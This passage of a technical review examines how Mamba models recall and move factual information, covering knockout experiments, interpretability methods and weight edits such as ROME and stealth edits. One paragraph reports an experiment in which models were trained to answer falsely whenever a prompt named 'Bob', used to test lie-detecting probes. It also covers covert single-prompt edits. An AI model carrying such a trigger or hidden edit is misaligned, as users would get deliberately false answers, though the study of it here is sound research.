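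When they blocked only the subject's last token, the early loss was greatest around layers 20 and 21. They infer that the model needs to have recognised the subject by this depth. But $a_k$ also feeds the scan output at token $k$ itself, so the ablation disturbs processing at "Jordan" as well as what later tokens receive. According to the patching experiments, that processing continues up to about layer 28. The loss near layer 20 therefore need not come from blocking information between tokens. The loss at layers 43 to 48 is better evidence of movement between tokens, because processing at the subject is mostly finished by then.

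In the later layers, blocking only the subject's last token did less harm than blocking the whole subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the information is in the subject's earlier tokens. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the three tokens that make up "Eiffel" are more informative than "Tower".

The method hides the subject from every later token, so it can't show whether the information went straight to the last token or passed through the words in between. It also can't identify exactly which layers move the information, because it uses windows of ten layers. A window centred on layer 45, for example, covers roughly layers 40 to 50.

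### Blocking single links

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked individual links despite the leakage. In each layer of a nine-layer window, they set $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero in all channels for the links from a chosen group of tokens to the last token. The standard Mamba-2 code runs faster by not building the full matrix, so they had to rewrite the layer to build it.

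The main comparison used 672 facts from CounterFact that all its models answered correctly. The models were three sizes of Mamba-1 (up to 2.8 billion parameters), three sizes of Mamba-2 (up to 2.7 billion), three sizes of GPT-2, and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of the Mamba-1 type. Three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models were added to check the transformer results. The patterns hardly changed when each model was instead tested on all the facts it knew.

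| Tokens blocked from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | loss in late-intermediate layers | loss in late-intermediate layers | loss in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation | loss, then a rise, in later layers | loss, then a rise, in later layers | GPT-2: large loss in early layers, fading later |
| First token | little effect | little effect | clear loss in nearly all models |
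| Last token itself | rise towards 1 in the final layers | no such rise | little effect |

The subject's links to the last token mattered in every model. In the Mamba models, they mattered at roughly 70% of the depth, which is about layer 45 in a model with 64 layers. That is in the middle of the range that Sen Sharma and colleagues found by their other method.

The knockout seemed to harm the smallest Mamba models much more, mostly because its nine-layer window covers 37.5% of their layers but only 14% of the layers in Mamba-2.8B. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

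Sen Sharma and colleagues saw the largest losses from blocking the relation words in the early to middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that Mamba depended on the relation's links only in later layers. These results may be compatible, because Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked everything the relation words send, including what they send to one another. The relation words might first combine their information among themselves and pass the result to the last token later.

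Leakage is a second possible explanation. The relation usually comes at the end of the prompt, often within three tokens of the last one, which is close enough for Mamba's convolution to pass information from the relation to the last token without using the blocked links. GPT-2 has no convolution, so some of the difference between the two models in the early layers may come from the method.

### The first token

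Transformers often attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern known as the attention sink. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token hurt GPT-2 and nearly all the other transformers they tested, but made little difference in Mamba. They connect this with earlier evidence that the softmax encourages such sinks.

A later study of Falcon-Mamba complicates this explanation, because it indicates that a sink can form without a softmax. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed the model's hidden attention and scored how strongly it concentrated on the first token, using 200 of the 4,096 channels they count in each layer. The score rose with depth, and in the final layers the first token outweighed nearly all the others. Nguyen and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of Mamba, that the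 vectors of later tokens tend to line up with the first token's vector.

The two findings are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues measured the size of the hidden attention weights, while Endy and colleagues measured how the answer changes when those weights are removed. A large weight on the first token may deliver much the same vector for every fact, in which case removing it would not favour one answer over another. A map of hidden attention therefore cannot replace a knockout experiment for finding where a fact travels.

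### The last token's link to itself

When Endy and colleagues blocked the link $\alpha_{tt}$ from the last token to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They traced this strange effect to the last layer alone. The probability also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba, but not in Mamba-2. The researchers do not explain the result.

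Blocking this link removes $C_tB_tx_t$, the part of the current input that passes through the state. The last token's own vector still reaches the output through the residual stream, the gate and the term $D_tx_t$, which bypasses the state.

One possible explanation is that this part of the last layer normally limits the model's confidence. Language models have to spread probability over many plausible next words, and a component that evens out the logits would help them do so. Removing it would concentrate probability on whichever word was already the most probable. For example, if the top word is twice as probable as the second, multiplying all logits by ten makes it 1,024 times as probable. The test included only facts that the models answered correctly, so the top word was always the right one. If this explanation is correct, the same knockout would make the model just as confident in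 its wrong answers, which is easy to check with facts it gets wrong. Until someone does so, the rise is poor evidence that the last layer suppresses facts in particular.

### Slow and fast channels

In Mamba, the link between two words weakens with every token between them, at a rate that differs from channel to channel, whereas a transformer can connect distant words as easily as neighbouring ones. Endy and colleagues used these different rates to test which channels carry the subject's information. They write the decay at token $t$ as $\bar{A}^{\Delta_t}$, where $\bar{A}$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 and $\Delta_t$ is the timestep. A channel keeps its content for a long time if $\bar{A}$ is near 1 and loses it almost at once if $\bar{A}$ is near 0. They ranked the channels by $\bar{A}$, called the slowest-decaying third "context-dependent" and the fastest-decaying third "context-independent",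 and blocked the subject's links to the last token in one third of the channels at a time.

Blocking the slow third of the channels had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fast third had little or no effect. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. For links from the relation, the first token and the last token, blocking the slow third and blocking the fast third gave similar results.

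Much of the result for the subject follows from arithmetic. Over five tokens, a channel that keeps 90% of its content at each step retains 59% of it, while a channel that keeps 20% retains 0.03%. In the second channel, the link from the subject to the last token is almost zero even before anyone blocks it. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the direct links matter little because the subject's information moves in short hops from word to word. But it does not show that slow channels specialise in facts, and Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational. The ranking is also only approximate, because a large timestep can make even a slow channel lose its content.

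### Does the single-link test answer the objection?

Endy and colleagues argue that their straightforward version of knockout works because it reproduces the pattern known from transformers. This is a good argument for the subject. Leakage lets information get around the block, so it should normally make a knockout look less harmful than it is. If enough information had leaked, blocking the subject's links would have had no effect.

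The detour is also longer than the width of the convolution suggests, because information can move three tokens in each layer, or 27 tokens over a window of nine layers. That is more than the length of most of these prompts. The right answer still became less probable, so Mamba must depend on the scan's direct links for at least part of what it needs from the subject. This does not conflict with the failed first attempt by Sen Sharma and colleagues, who observed that the model could often still refer to a blocked token. A model can do that even if the right answer has become less probable.

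A knockout that has no effect is much harder to interpret. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, for example, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models on an artificial number-sequence task whose answer depends on three neighbouring tokens, a "key" and two "anchors" that specify what to do with it. When they set all the scan's links from these three tokens to later ones to zero, the models' outputs barely changed. Read as an ordinary knockout, this would suggest that the three tokens did not matter, although they completely determine the answer.

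To find how the information moved between tokens, Chen and colleagues replaced the later tokens' vectors just after the convolution with those from a sequence with different anchors. The outputs changed to match the other sequence in nearly all cases. The convolution had therefore carried the information, with almost no contribution from the scan.

Leakage can also make information appear to come from the wrong word. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined models trained to look up the value that belongs to a given key. Their convolution left the values in place but shifted the keys by one position, so each key arrived at its value's position. Blocking a link from that position would remove information about both the key and the value. If language models do something similar with names, some of the information about "Jordan" may be passed on from the position of "plays", and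 in a knockout it would appear to come from the relation.

The single-link test therefore shows that the subject's effect is detectable despite leakage, but it doesn't prevent leakage, so the absence of an effect from early relation words remains doubtful. The finding that the subject's information moves at about 70% of the depth is much safer, because two methods with different weaknesses point to the same layers. Mean ablation can't isolate the last token, as single-link knockout does, but it blocks the route through the convolution that knockout leaves open.

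A researcher could combine the strengths of the two by computing the scan in each layer a second time with the subject's $a$ vectors replaced by averages, using the result only for the last token, and keeping the original outputs everywhere else. This would block both routes from the subject to the last token within the layer and leave the words in between unchanged. It avoids the problem with SiLU because it recomputes the mixture without the subject instead of splitting it.

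A newer design avoids the problem at its source. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, dropped the separate convolution and instead let each state update take in the current input and the previous one:

$$S_t = A_tS_{t-1} + \beta_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1} + \gamma_tB_tx_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ are weights that depend on the current token. No nonlinear function comes between the mixing of the two inputs and the state, so for any later token $i$ the contribution of token $j$ is again a separate term:

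$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i\cdots A_{j+2})\,(A_{j+1}\gamma_j + \beta_{j+1})\,B_j$$

Setting this to zero removes everything that token $j$ contributed to the state for token $i$, and Mamba-3 has no convolution that could carry the information past the block. Mamba-3 would therefore allow a cleaner knockout than either of its predecessors. Its MLP layers do not move information between tokens, but they may handle some of the factual recall, so a result from Mamba-3 might not apply to the older models.

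## Do other tasks and stricter tests support localisation in Mamba?

Researchers have also traced how Mamba performs tasks other than factual recall. In some of these, the answer appears in the prompt, and the model only has to carry it to the last token. Such tasks cannot reveal where the weights store facts, but they show how Mamba moves information about a name, which factual recall also requires.

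### Choosing the right name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, traced how a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers completes a sentence with the correct name. One prompt introduces three friends, "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", and its second sentence stops at "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model should continue with "Lucas", the only name that occurs once. It answers about 96% of such prompts correctly. The paper concentrates on prompts with three names because the two-name version was so easy that its results were misleading.

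The researchers first changed one name in the prompt, then copied a single layer's input at a single token from that run into the original run. In a separate test, they set each layer's output to zero. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most in both tests.

They then searched for the layers that have to move information between tokens. They fed the convolution in every layer inputs from the changed prompt, so that nothing specific to the original prompt could pass between tokens. Then they restored the original inputs one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always chosen first, and layer 15 was also in every set of layers found this way. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, so it apparently matters mainly for how it processes each token separately.

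Layer 39 is about 80% of the way through the network. In Mamba-2.8B, information about the subject of a fact reaches the last token about 70% of the way through. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both cases a few late layers move most of the information. Layer 39 also moves information almost exclusively to the last token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used an automated search to find a circuit, a limited set of connections that can perform the task. When they removed the circuit's connections from layer 39 to every token but the last, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

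To examine how layer 39 represents names, researchers recorded the scan input $x$ for each name and averaged it over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the layer represents names linearly, as directions.

The averages for the three names in the first sentence could be swapped with one another, but swaps between first and second mentions worked much less well. Layer 39's convolution covers only neighbouring tokens, so it cannot detect that a name appeared in the previous sentence. An earlier layer must already have marked the repetition. Layer 39 is thus a bottleneck in a longer process that remains mostly unexplained.

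### Names enter the state one token late

In layer 39, the convolution carries "Isaac" to the next token, here the comma, and the scan takes it into the recurrent state there rather than at its own position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by replacing the convolution's inputs separately for each offset and finding that the input from the preceding token was the one that mattered.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same delay in Mamba-130M on a copying task. In this task, a pair of tokens A B occurs early in the text, and the model should predict B after the next A. Most of the effect ran through the state of layer 17 of 24. The convolution combined A and B at the token after B, and the state stored the pair from that point on.

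*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this behaviour depends on the task in small models trained from scratch. In one task, Mamba was given 32 pairs of keys and values and had to return the value of one key. The models failed when the convolution covered only the current token and succeeded when it covered two. In nearly all successful models, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the start of the next pair. But in a second task, where key and value could be several words apart, a Mamba without any convolution still assigned the right answer a probability of 93.4% on average. It had learned to link key and value in one step and retrieve the value in another, much as a transformer does.

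The delay in the two language models makes it more likely that information about "Jordan" also bypasses a single-link knockout, although longer names may behave differently. In a few informal tests, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw content enter layer 39's state just after a name's first token, which in "Michael Jordan" would be at "Jordan". They did not test this with an intervention.

They also found that the convolution's weight for the token three places back is always zero in their model, probably because of a fault in the training code, so the convolution reaches back only two tokens per layer instead of three. If Mamba-2.8B has the same fault, its convolution can carry information past a knockout over a shorter distance than its nominal width suggests.

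### Methods that carry over from transformers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. All three methods work mainly on the residual stream, which transformers also have.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. They could also steer Mamba through its recurrent state, but doing both at once added only slightly to the effect, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the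 state.

The tuned lens uses a trained linear map at each layer to convert the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba, as in transformers, these predictions improve steadily with depth.

For the last method, the researchers trained models to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the residual stream on easy questions that mentioned "Alice". They then tested whether the probes could identify the true answers to hard questions that mentioned "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one standard probe scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer.

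Wang and colleagues compared the two architectures more directly. They used sparse autoencoders to break each model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then matched each feature in Pythia-160M to the closest one in Mamba-130M. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

The architecture thus seems to have little effect on what the residual stream represents and roughly how it develops with depth. This fits the finding that the linear readout of facts works about equally well in Mamba and Pythia. But Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for tracing circuits, and reading information from the residual stream does not show which component wrote it there.

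### Steering a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, claim to have located a component that limits Mamba's performance. They split the weights of Mamba-130M into many parts, few of which are active on any one input, and used entropy to measure how widely each layer's activity spreads over these parts. Entropy peaked at 1.19 in layer 20 of 24, compared with 1.04 in layers 0 to 18. They interpret the peak as a place where varied information has to pass through a few parameters, and trace much of the peak to the learned bias of the timestep.

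Within that layer, Mohan and colleagues selected the 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activations varied most with the input, and set each to zero in turn. For 435 of them, next-token accuracy dropped by at least 2%, and for another 155 it hardly changed. They then steered the model by multiplying the activations of the 435 by 5 and those of the 155 by 2, with no further training. They report an average improvement of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks. In the original Mamba-130M, the score for finding a detail hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%.

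These results are weak evidence of a narrow bottleneck, because the selected subspaces make up 87% of the layer. The benchmark figures also conflict. The main comparison shows a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in a second comparison the steered model scores 72.5%, the same as the unsteered one. Steering neighbouring layers lowered the score in that second comparison, so amplification may do less harm at layer 20 than at other layers even if layer 20 is not a bottleneck.

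In their experiment on facts, removing the selected subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) on prompts for all nine relations tested. The increases ranged from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals. GPT-2's perplexity changed much less and often fell. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba encodes facts in a few overlapping subspaces. But disabling most of a layer could harm any prediction, and they tested only factual prompts, so the damage may not be specific to facts.

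### The state sink

A stricter test comes from Jiang and Zhang, who asked whether the units that a probe picks out are really the ones responsible for an effect. They studied what they call the state sink, Mamba's counterpart to the attention sink. At boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text, many units have an unusually large timestep $\Delta_t$, which makes them overwrite their old state. (Jiang and Zhang call the timestep a gate, but it is separate from the gate $g$ that multiplies the scan output.)

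Their probe measures how strongly each unit's timestep responds to four classes of token, compared with the unit's average on other tokens. A unit is a channel in Mamba-1 and a head in Mamba-2. It counts as a specialist if only its response to the opening marker exceeds a fixed threshold. Specialists make up 29.4% of the channels in Mamba-1 2.8B, but only 5.0% of the heads (254) in Mamba-2 2.7B.

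The researchers then silenced the specialists by setting $g$ to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose, both on the first eight tokens of a text and where the next token was a newline. A rise of one nat in loss divides the right token's probability by about 2.7. As a control, they silenced equal numbers of random units. In both architectures, silencing the specialists raised loss on the first eight tokens more than silencing random units did, which many studies would accept as enough evidence to call the specialists the circuit.

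Jiang and Zhang went on to choose a second set of Mamba-2 heads, equal in size, by taking those with the highest activation. The two sets share only 13 of 254 heads in the 2.7B model and 11 of 251 in the 1.3B model. The table shows the rise in loss beyond that caused by random heads, in nats:

| Silenced heads | 1.3B, text start | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, text start | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
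| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists only | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads only | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The second set had the larger effect in every column, so the specialists are not the only heads that matter. The lower rows show that the reason varies. For newlines in the 2.7B model, each set still did clear damage without the shared heads, which is the best evidence that two separate groups contribute. At the start of a text in the same model, the second set's effect came entirely from the 13 shared heads. In the 1.3B model, the specialists that were not shared mattered less than random heads, so the probe mostly selected the wrong heads in that model.

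### Changing the timestep or silencing the output

In Mamba-2, the large timestep by which the probe selected the specialist heads explains little of their effect. When Jiang and Zhang removed the timestep's dependence on the current token, or replaced the timestep with a median value, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. If the large timestep were what made these heads important, changing it should have done about as much damage as silencing them.

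In Mamba-1 2.8B, setting the timestep to zero raised the loss at the start of a text by 1.71 nats, nearly as much as the 1.87 from silencing the channels. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the probe's channels carry the effect in Mamba-1. They caution that this intervention is stronger than the one in Mamba-2, where a learned bias keeps the timestep above zero. The timestep also scales what a token writes to the state, so a channel whose timestep is held at zero stores nothing, which is close to silencing it. Setting the timestep to its median value instead raised the loss by only 0.39 nats in Mamba-1 2.8B, against 0.03 in Mamba-2 2.7B. The timestep still matters more in Mamba-1, but by less than the results from setting it to zero suggest.

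A retrieval test complicates the contrast further. Both models retrieved a detail hidden in a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial when the specialists were silenced, but silencing one random set of units made no difference. Silencing the non-specialists with the largest timestep activations made Mamba-1 fail all 30 trials, while Mamba-2 still succeeded in all of them. The evidence that this task depends specifically on the specialists is therefore stronger for Mamba-2 than for Mamba-1.

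### Why a shared timestep could matter

Each Mamba-1 channel has its own timestep, so one channel can clear its state at the start of a text and another at a newline. The 64 channels in a Mamba-2 head share a timestep, so if some must reset at the start of a text and others at newlines, that timestep has to respond to both. A probe for a single class of token will then miss many of these heads. In Mamba-2 2.7B, 35.4% of heads responded to exactly two classes.

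Sharing may also explain why changing the timestep has so little effect. Silencing a head removes everything its 64 channels contribute, including much that is unrelated to boundaries, while changing the timestep alters only how quickly the channels take in and lose information.

To test whether grouping alone produces the difference, Jiang and Zhang sorted Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64 and classified each group by its average. About 29% of the groups were still specialists, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. A timestep that the channels share during training is therefore a more likely cause than coarse measurement, although the architectures also differ in other ways, such as state size.

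### What carries over to facts

Jiang and Zhang recommend re-examining earlier localisations on models with shared timesteps, including those of Sen Sharma and colleagues. That example does not fit well because Sen Sharma and colleagues traced facts in Mamba-2.8B, a Mamba-1 model with a separate timestep for each channel. They also found the early and late sites by restoring activations, not by selecting units with a probe. A result about boundary tokens does not refute those findings.

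A claim about localisation can go further than its evidence. Restoring a vector at "Jordan" shows that the vector is enough to bring back "basketball" in that experiment, but other layers or channels might do the same. In transformers, for example, facts can be retrieved through alternative paths, and edits can work far from the tracing peak.

Among the findings about facts, this objection applies most to the claim that slow-decaying channels carry the subject's information to the last token. Endy and colleagues selected these channels by decay rate alone. A stricter test would select an equal number of channels by another criterion, such as the size of their hidden attention weights from the subject. It would then leave the shared channels out of both sets and block the rest of each set in turn. If the probability of "basketball" fell in both cases, the decay rate would have identified only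 some of the channels that carry the subject's information.

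## Can a fact be edited by changing Mamba's weights?

In 2024, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to change single facts in Mamba-2.8B. Mamba has no MLP for ROME to edit, so they tried editing each block's three large projections instead. Edits succeeded in all three over a range of layers. Editing $W_o$ gave the best results, but its position in the block could explain this just as well as facts being stored there.

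### A key and a value for each projection

ROME treats a matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. Its derivation requires only that the matrix turn one vector into another, so any of Mamba's projections will do. At the subject's last token, the three offer different keys and values:

| Matrix | Key | Value | Steps from the value to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | block input $h$ (2,560 numbers) | $a$ (5,120) | convolution, SiLU, scan, gate, $W_o$ |
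| $W_g$ | block input $h$ (2,560) | gate before SiLU (5,120) | SiLU, multiplication by $y$, $W_o$ |
| $W_o$ | product $y \otimes g$ (5,120) | block output $u$ (2,560) | none |

An edit to $W_o$ is the closest to the original method. The edit's value can be any vector, and the block adds that vector directly to the residual stream.

An edit to $W_g$ can only rescale each channel's scan output, so it has no effect on a channel whose output is zero. The gate's SiLU function also never falls below about −0.28. A channel with scan output $y = 2$ and gate value $g = 0.7$ contributes 1.4, and an edit can raise this without limit but cannot lower it below about −0.56. There may still be many ways to reach a wanted result, because 5,120 channels feed 2,560 outputs.

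An edit to $W_a$ changes the input to the scan, and therefore the recurrent state. The convolution spreads the new $a$ over the subject's last token and the three after it. At each of these tokens, the altered $x$ also determines the timestep, $B_t$ and $C_t$, so the edit affects both what the layer writes and how much of the old state it keeps. In the simplest case, where the state is a weighted average, suppose the old state is 2, the input is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The new state is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9$. If an edit raises the input to 3 and $\lambda$ to 0.5, the state becomes $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$, and the old state's contribution drops from 1.8 to 1.0. An edit meant to insert a fact could also erase some of what the layer had kept from earlier words.

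This altered state affects later tokens within the edited layer. Edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ do not change that layer's state and affect later tokens only through the layers above.

### From Macron to England

Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", which the edited model should complete with "England" instead of "France". The edit to $W_o$ in a chosen layer works as follows.

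The researcher runs the prompt and records $y \otimes g$ at the last token of "Macron" as the key $k^*$. With all weights frozen, the researcher then uses gradient descent to find the value $v^*$, a block output at that token that makes "England" the likely answer while limiting other changes to the model's predictions. ROME's formula combines $k^*$, $v^*$ and the covariance of keys from ordinary text into a rank-one change to $W_o$. This change is the product of the column $v^* - W_o k^*$, which has 2,560 numbers, and a row of 5,120 numbers. These 7,680 numbers determine the change to about 13.1 million weights, or 0.5% of the model.

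When the edited model processes "Emmanuel Macron", the key is close to $k^*$, so the block's output is close to $v^*$. The layers above receive this output through the residual stream, and their scans carry it to "of", where the model predicts the next word. "Joe Biden" should produce a key that overlaps little with $k^*$, so the block's output for him hardly changes and the model still links him to the United States.

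For $W_g$ or $W_a$, the key is the block's input, and gradient descent optimises the gate before SiLU or the vector $a$, respectively. These keys carry less information in the early layers. In the first layer, the block's input is the embedding of the current token alone, so "Emmanuel Macron" and "Brigitte Macron" would produce the same key. The key for $W_o$ does reflect the first name, because the convolution and the scan come before it.

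### The sweep over 64 layers

The researchers tested each matrix in every layer on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact, for a total of 384,000 combinations of fact, layer and matrix. They used the same metrics as the original ROME experiments and published the results as curves, without a table of numbers.

Editing any of the three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early to middle layers. Editing $W_o$ gave the best overall score and the best generalisation, with competitive specificity. Generalisation and the overall score fell for both $W_g$ and $W_o$ after about layer 43, two thirds of the way through the network.

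$W_g$ also had sudden drops in some middle layers. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues call it unpredictable after layer 30.

According to the paper, edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalised poorly, but the project page says the problem was specificity. The paper's account is more credible because it directly contrasts $W_a$ with $W_g$ and $W_o$, where edits in the same layers generalised well.

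In any one layer, $W_a$ and $W_g$ have the same key and the same covariance, so a paraphrase triggers both edits equally strongly. The contrast between them must therefore arise after the multiplication. The convolution mixes the value from $W_a$ with information from the words around the name, and a paraphrase changes those words. This would explain why an edit to $W_a$ fitted to one wording does not carry over to another, but not why the problem occurs only in early layers.

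For comparison, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same sweep on the second matrix of each MLP in Pythia-2.8B. They conclude that $W_o$ can be edited with good generalisation and specificity at a range of layers, as that MLP matrix can in Pythia and the GPT models. Without the numbers behind the curves, the results support a broad similarity between the two models, but not a claim that either is easier to edit. The scores also compare only two candidate answers, so a high score does not establish that Mamba would write "England".

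### Did patching predict the best place?

The patching experiments gave conflicting evidence about which matrix to edit. The gate $g$ came closest to the pattern of a transformer's MLP, which suggests editing $W_g$, but its effect was very weak. The block output $u$ had a much stronger effect at the subject's last token, which suggests editing $W_o$. In the editing experiments, $W_o$ worked better than $W_g$.

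This is only weak support for patching, because $u$ combines both branches and should have the larger effect wherever the fact is stored. Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that editing $W_o$ works well because early-to-middle and late layers have different roles. That difference might explain which layers can be edited, but every layer contains all three matrices, so it cannot explain why editing $W_o$ works better than editing the other two.

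Patching did better at predicting the depth at which edits stop working. Information about the subject moves to later tokens at around layers 43 to 48. An edit to $W_o$ at "Macron" has to take effect before then, because its output can reach later tokens only through the layers above. The decline in the edits' effectiveness after layer 43 fits this well.

The same comparison is evidence against using the edits to locate stored facts. In the severing test, the blocks above about layer 28 add little at the subject's last token that recall depends on, yet $W_o$ edits start to become less effective only after layer 43. Edits appear to work wherever the new information can still reach the end of the prompt, even in blocks that contribute little to the original answer.

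Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for GPT-J in 2023 by comparing tracing and editing results fact by fact. Nobody has published that comparison for Mamba, so the evidence for Mamba comes from averages over many facts, and the tracing and editing experiments used different datasets.

### Why $W_o$ could win without storing the facts

If many places can override an answer, the best place to edit is the one that most directly controls the residual stream, which in a Mamba block is $W_o$.

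An edit to $W_o$ always adds a multiple of the same vector, $v^* - W_o k^*$, to the output, and the prompt's wording changes only the size of that multiple. An edit to $W_g$ also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the gate, but SiLU then distorts this change, and the block multiplies the result by a scan output $y$ that depends on the preceding words. The direction of the change in the final output can therefore vary between prompts. This difference alone could make edits to $W_o$ generalise better, wherever the fact is stored.

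The number of dimensions may also help. Keys for $W_o$ have 5,120 dimensions and keys for the other two have 2,560, which leaves $W_o$ more room to separate one subject from another. The size of this advantage depends on how many of those directions ordinary text already uses.

A fairer comparison would give all edits the same target. For example, a researcher could take the output $u$ that a $W_o$ edit produces at "Macron" and fit a $W_g$ edit in the same layer to produce the same $u$. The layers above would then receive the same input for the original prompt and give the same answer, so the two edits could differ only on paraphrases and other subjects. If no gate can produce that $u$, the failure is due to the limits of SiLU and $y$ and is not evidence about where the fact is stored. The published sweep does not separate these cases.

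Work on fine-tuning also suggests that the projections are simply effective places to change Mamba. *Parameter Efficient Mamba Tuning via Projector-targeted Diagonal-centric Linear Transformation* (2024) reports that training only the projections adapts Mamba to new tasks better than training both the projections and the state-space parameters. In a vision transformer, by contrast, tuning attention and the MLPs together worked best. Adapting a model to a task is very different from editing a single fact, but both depend on how strongly the chosen weights affect the output.

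### Correcting one prompt at a time

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for overriding. Its method corrected individual answers in Mamba-1.4B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J without trying to find the stored fact. For Mamba, the method relies on the block having the same outer form as a gated MLP, with the scan output in place of one of the MLP's branches.

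Their edit replaces one row of $W_g$ and the matching column of $W_o$. The new row makes a single gate channel respond to the chosen prompt, and the new column then supplies the corrected output. The edit acts at the last token of the prompt, not of the subject. It is meant to change the answer to that prompt only, so generalisation to paraphrases, which is a goal of ROME, would count as a fault.

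For each model, Sutton and colleagues chose prompts from CounterFact and ZsRE, a set of factual questions, that the model had not answered as expected. They made 1,000 corrections from each set, one at a time, at various depths. An edit counted as successful only if the first new word was right and the generated text contained the whole target answer, a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated the edited channel. Finding an output that produced the right answer was harder in early layers, and edits worked best about halfway through the models.

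The models probably didn't know some of these answers, and in those cases the edit must have added a fact rather than rewritten a stored one. In Mamba-2.8B, restoring the vector at the prompt's last token had almost no effect on the answer before about layer 46 of 64, so the tracing results give no reason to edit that token halfway through the layers. Nobody has traced the smaller Mamba-1.4B in the same way, but the results suggest that a place with little role in recall can still control the answer.

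The channel can respond to one prompt and not to others with the same relation only if its input at the last token differs between subjects. Some information about the subject may therefore reach the last token well before it begins to affect the answer.

The same researchers derived a limit on unwanted activations. It depends on the intrinsic dimension $n$ of the vectors in the edited layer, which measures how easily a linear boundary separates the vectors of two random prompts. The probability that a random prompt activates the edit is at most

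$$2^{-(1+n)/2}$$

With $n = 19$ this is 1 in 1,024, and with $n = 5$ it is 1 in 8. The estimated dimension was usually far below the number of entries in the vector, and it was low in early layers.

This mattered most when they made many corrections together, by inserting an extra block that held 1,000 or 4,000 corrections, each with its own detector. Very few other prompts activated these detectors, and the models' other text hardly changed. In Mamba's early layers, however, a prompt meant for one correction activated another's detector considerably more often. Mamba can thus hold thousands of corrections in added weights, but each works only for its exact prompt.

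### Many edits and indirect consequences

Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test batches or sequences of edits. The closest later work, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), adapted MEMIT, which inserts many facts together, to Mamba-2.8B, following the earlier ROME study. Edits that departed further from the original facts did more damage to the model, as they did in Llama 3 8B. Most questions about multiple edits remain open, including how many facts can be inserted into Mamba.

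Results from transformers give reason to expect problems when many edits are made to Mamba in sequence. *BetaEdit* (2026) tested long sequences of CounterFact edits on a Qwen3 model. After 10,000 edits, four editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, had zero efficacy. The paper's new method kept 78.5% efficacy, but its specificity was 3.8%, down from 13.0% in the shortest run.

The size of a Mamba matrix also limits how many facts an editor can change in it. If a key has $n$ numbers, the matrix can return freely chosen values for at most $n$ independent keys. For $W_o$, $n$ is 5,120, and for $W_a$ and $W_g$ it is 2,560. The practical limit must be lower because the matrix also has to keep its existing outputs. An editor could spread the facts over Mamba's 64 layers, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

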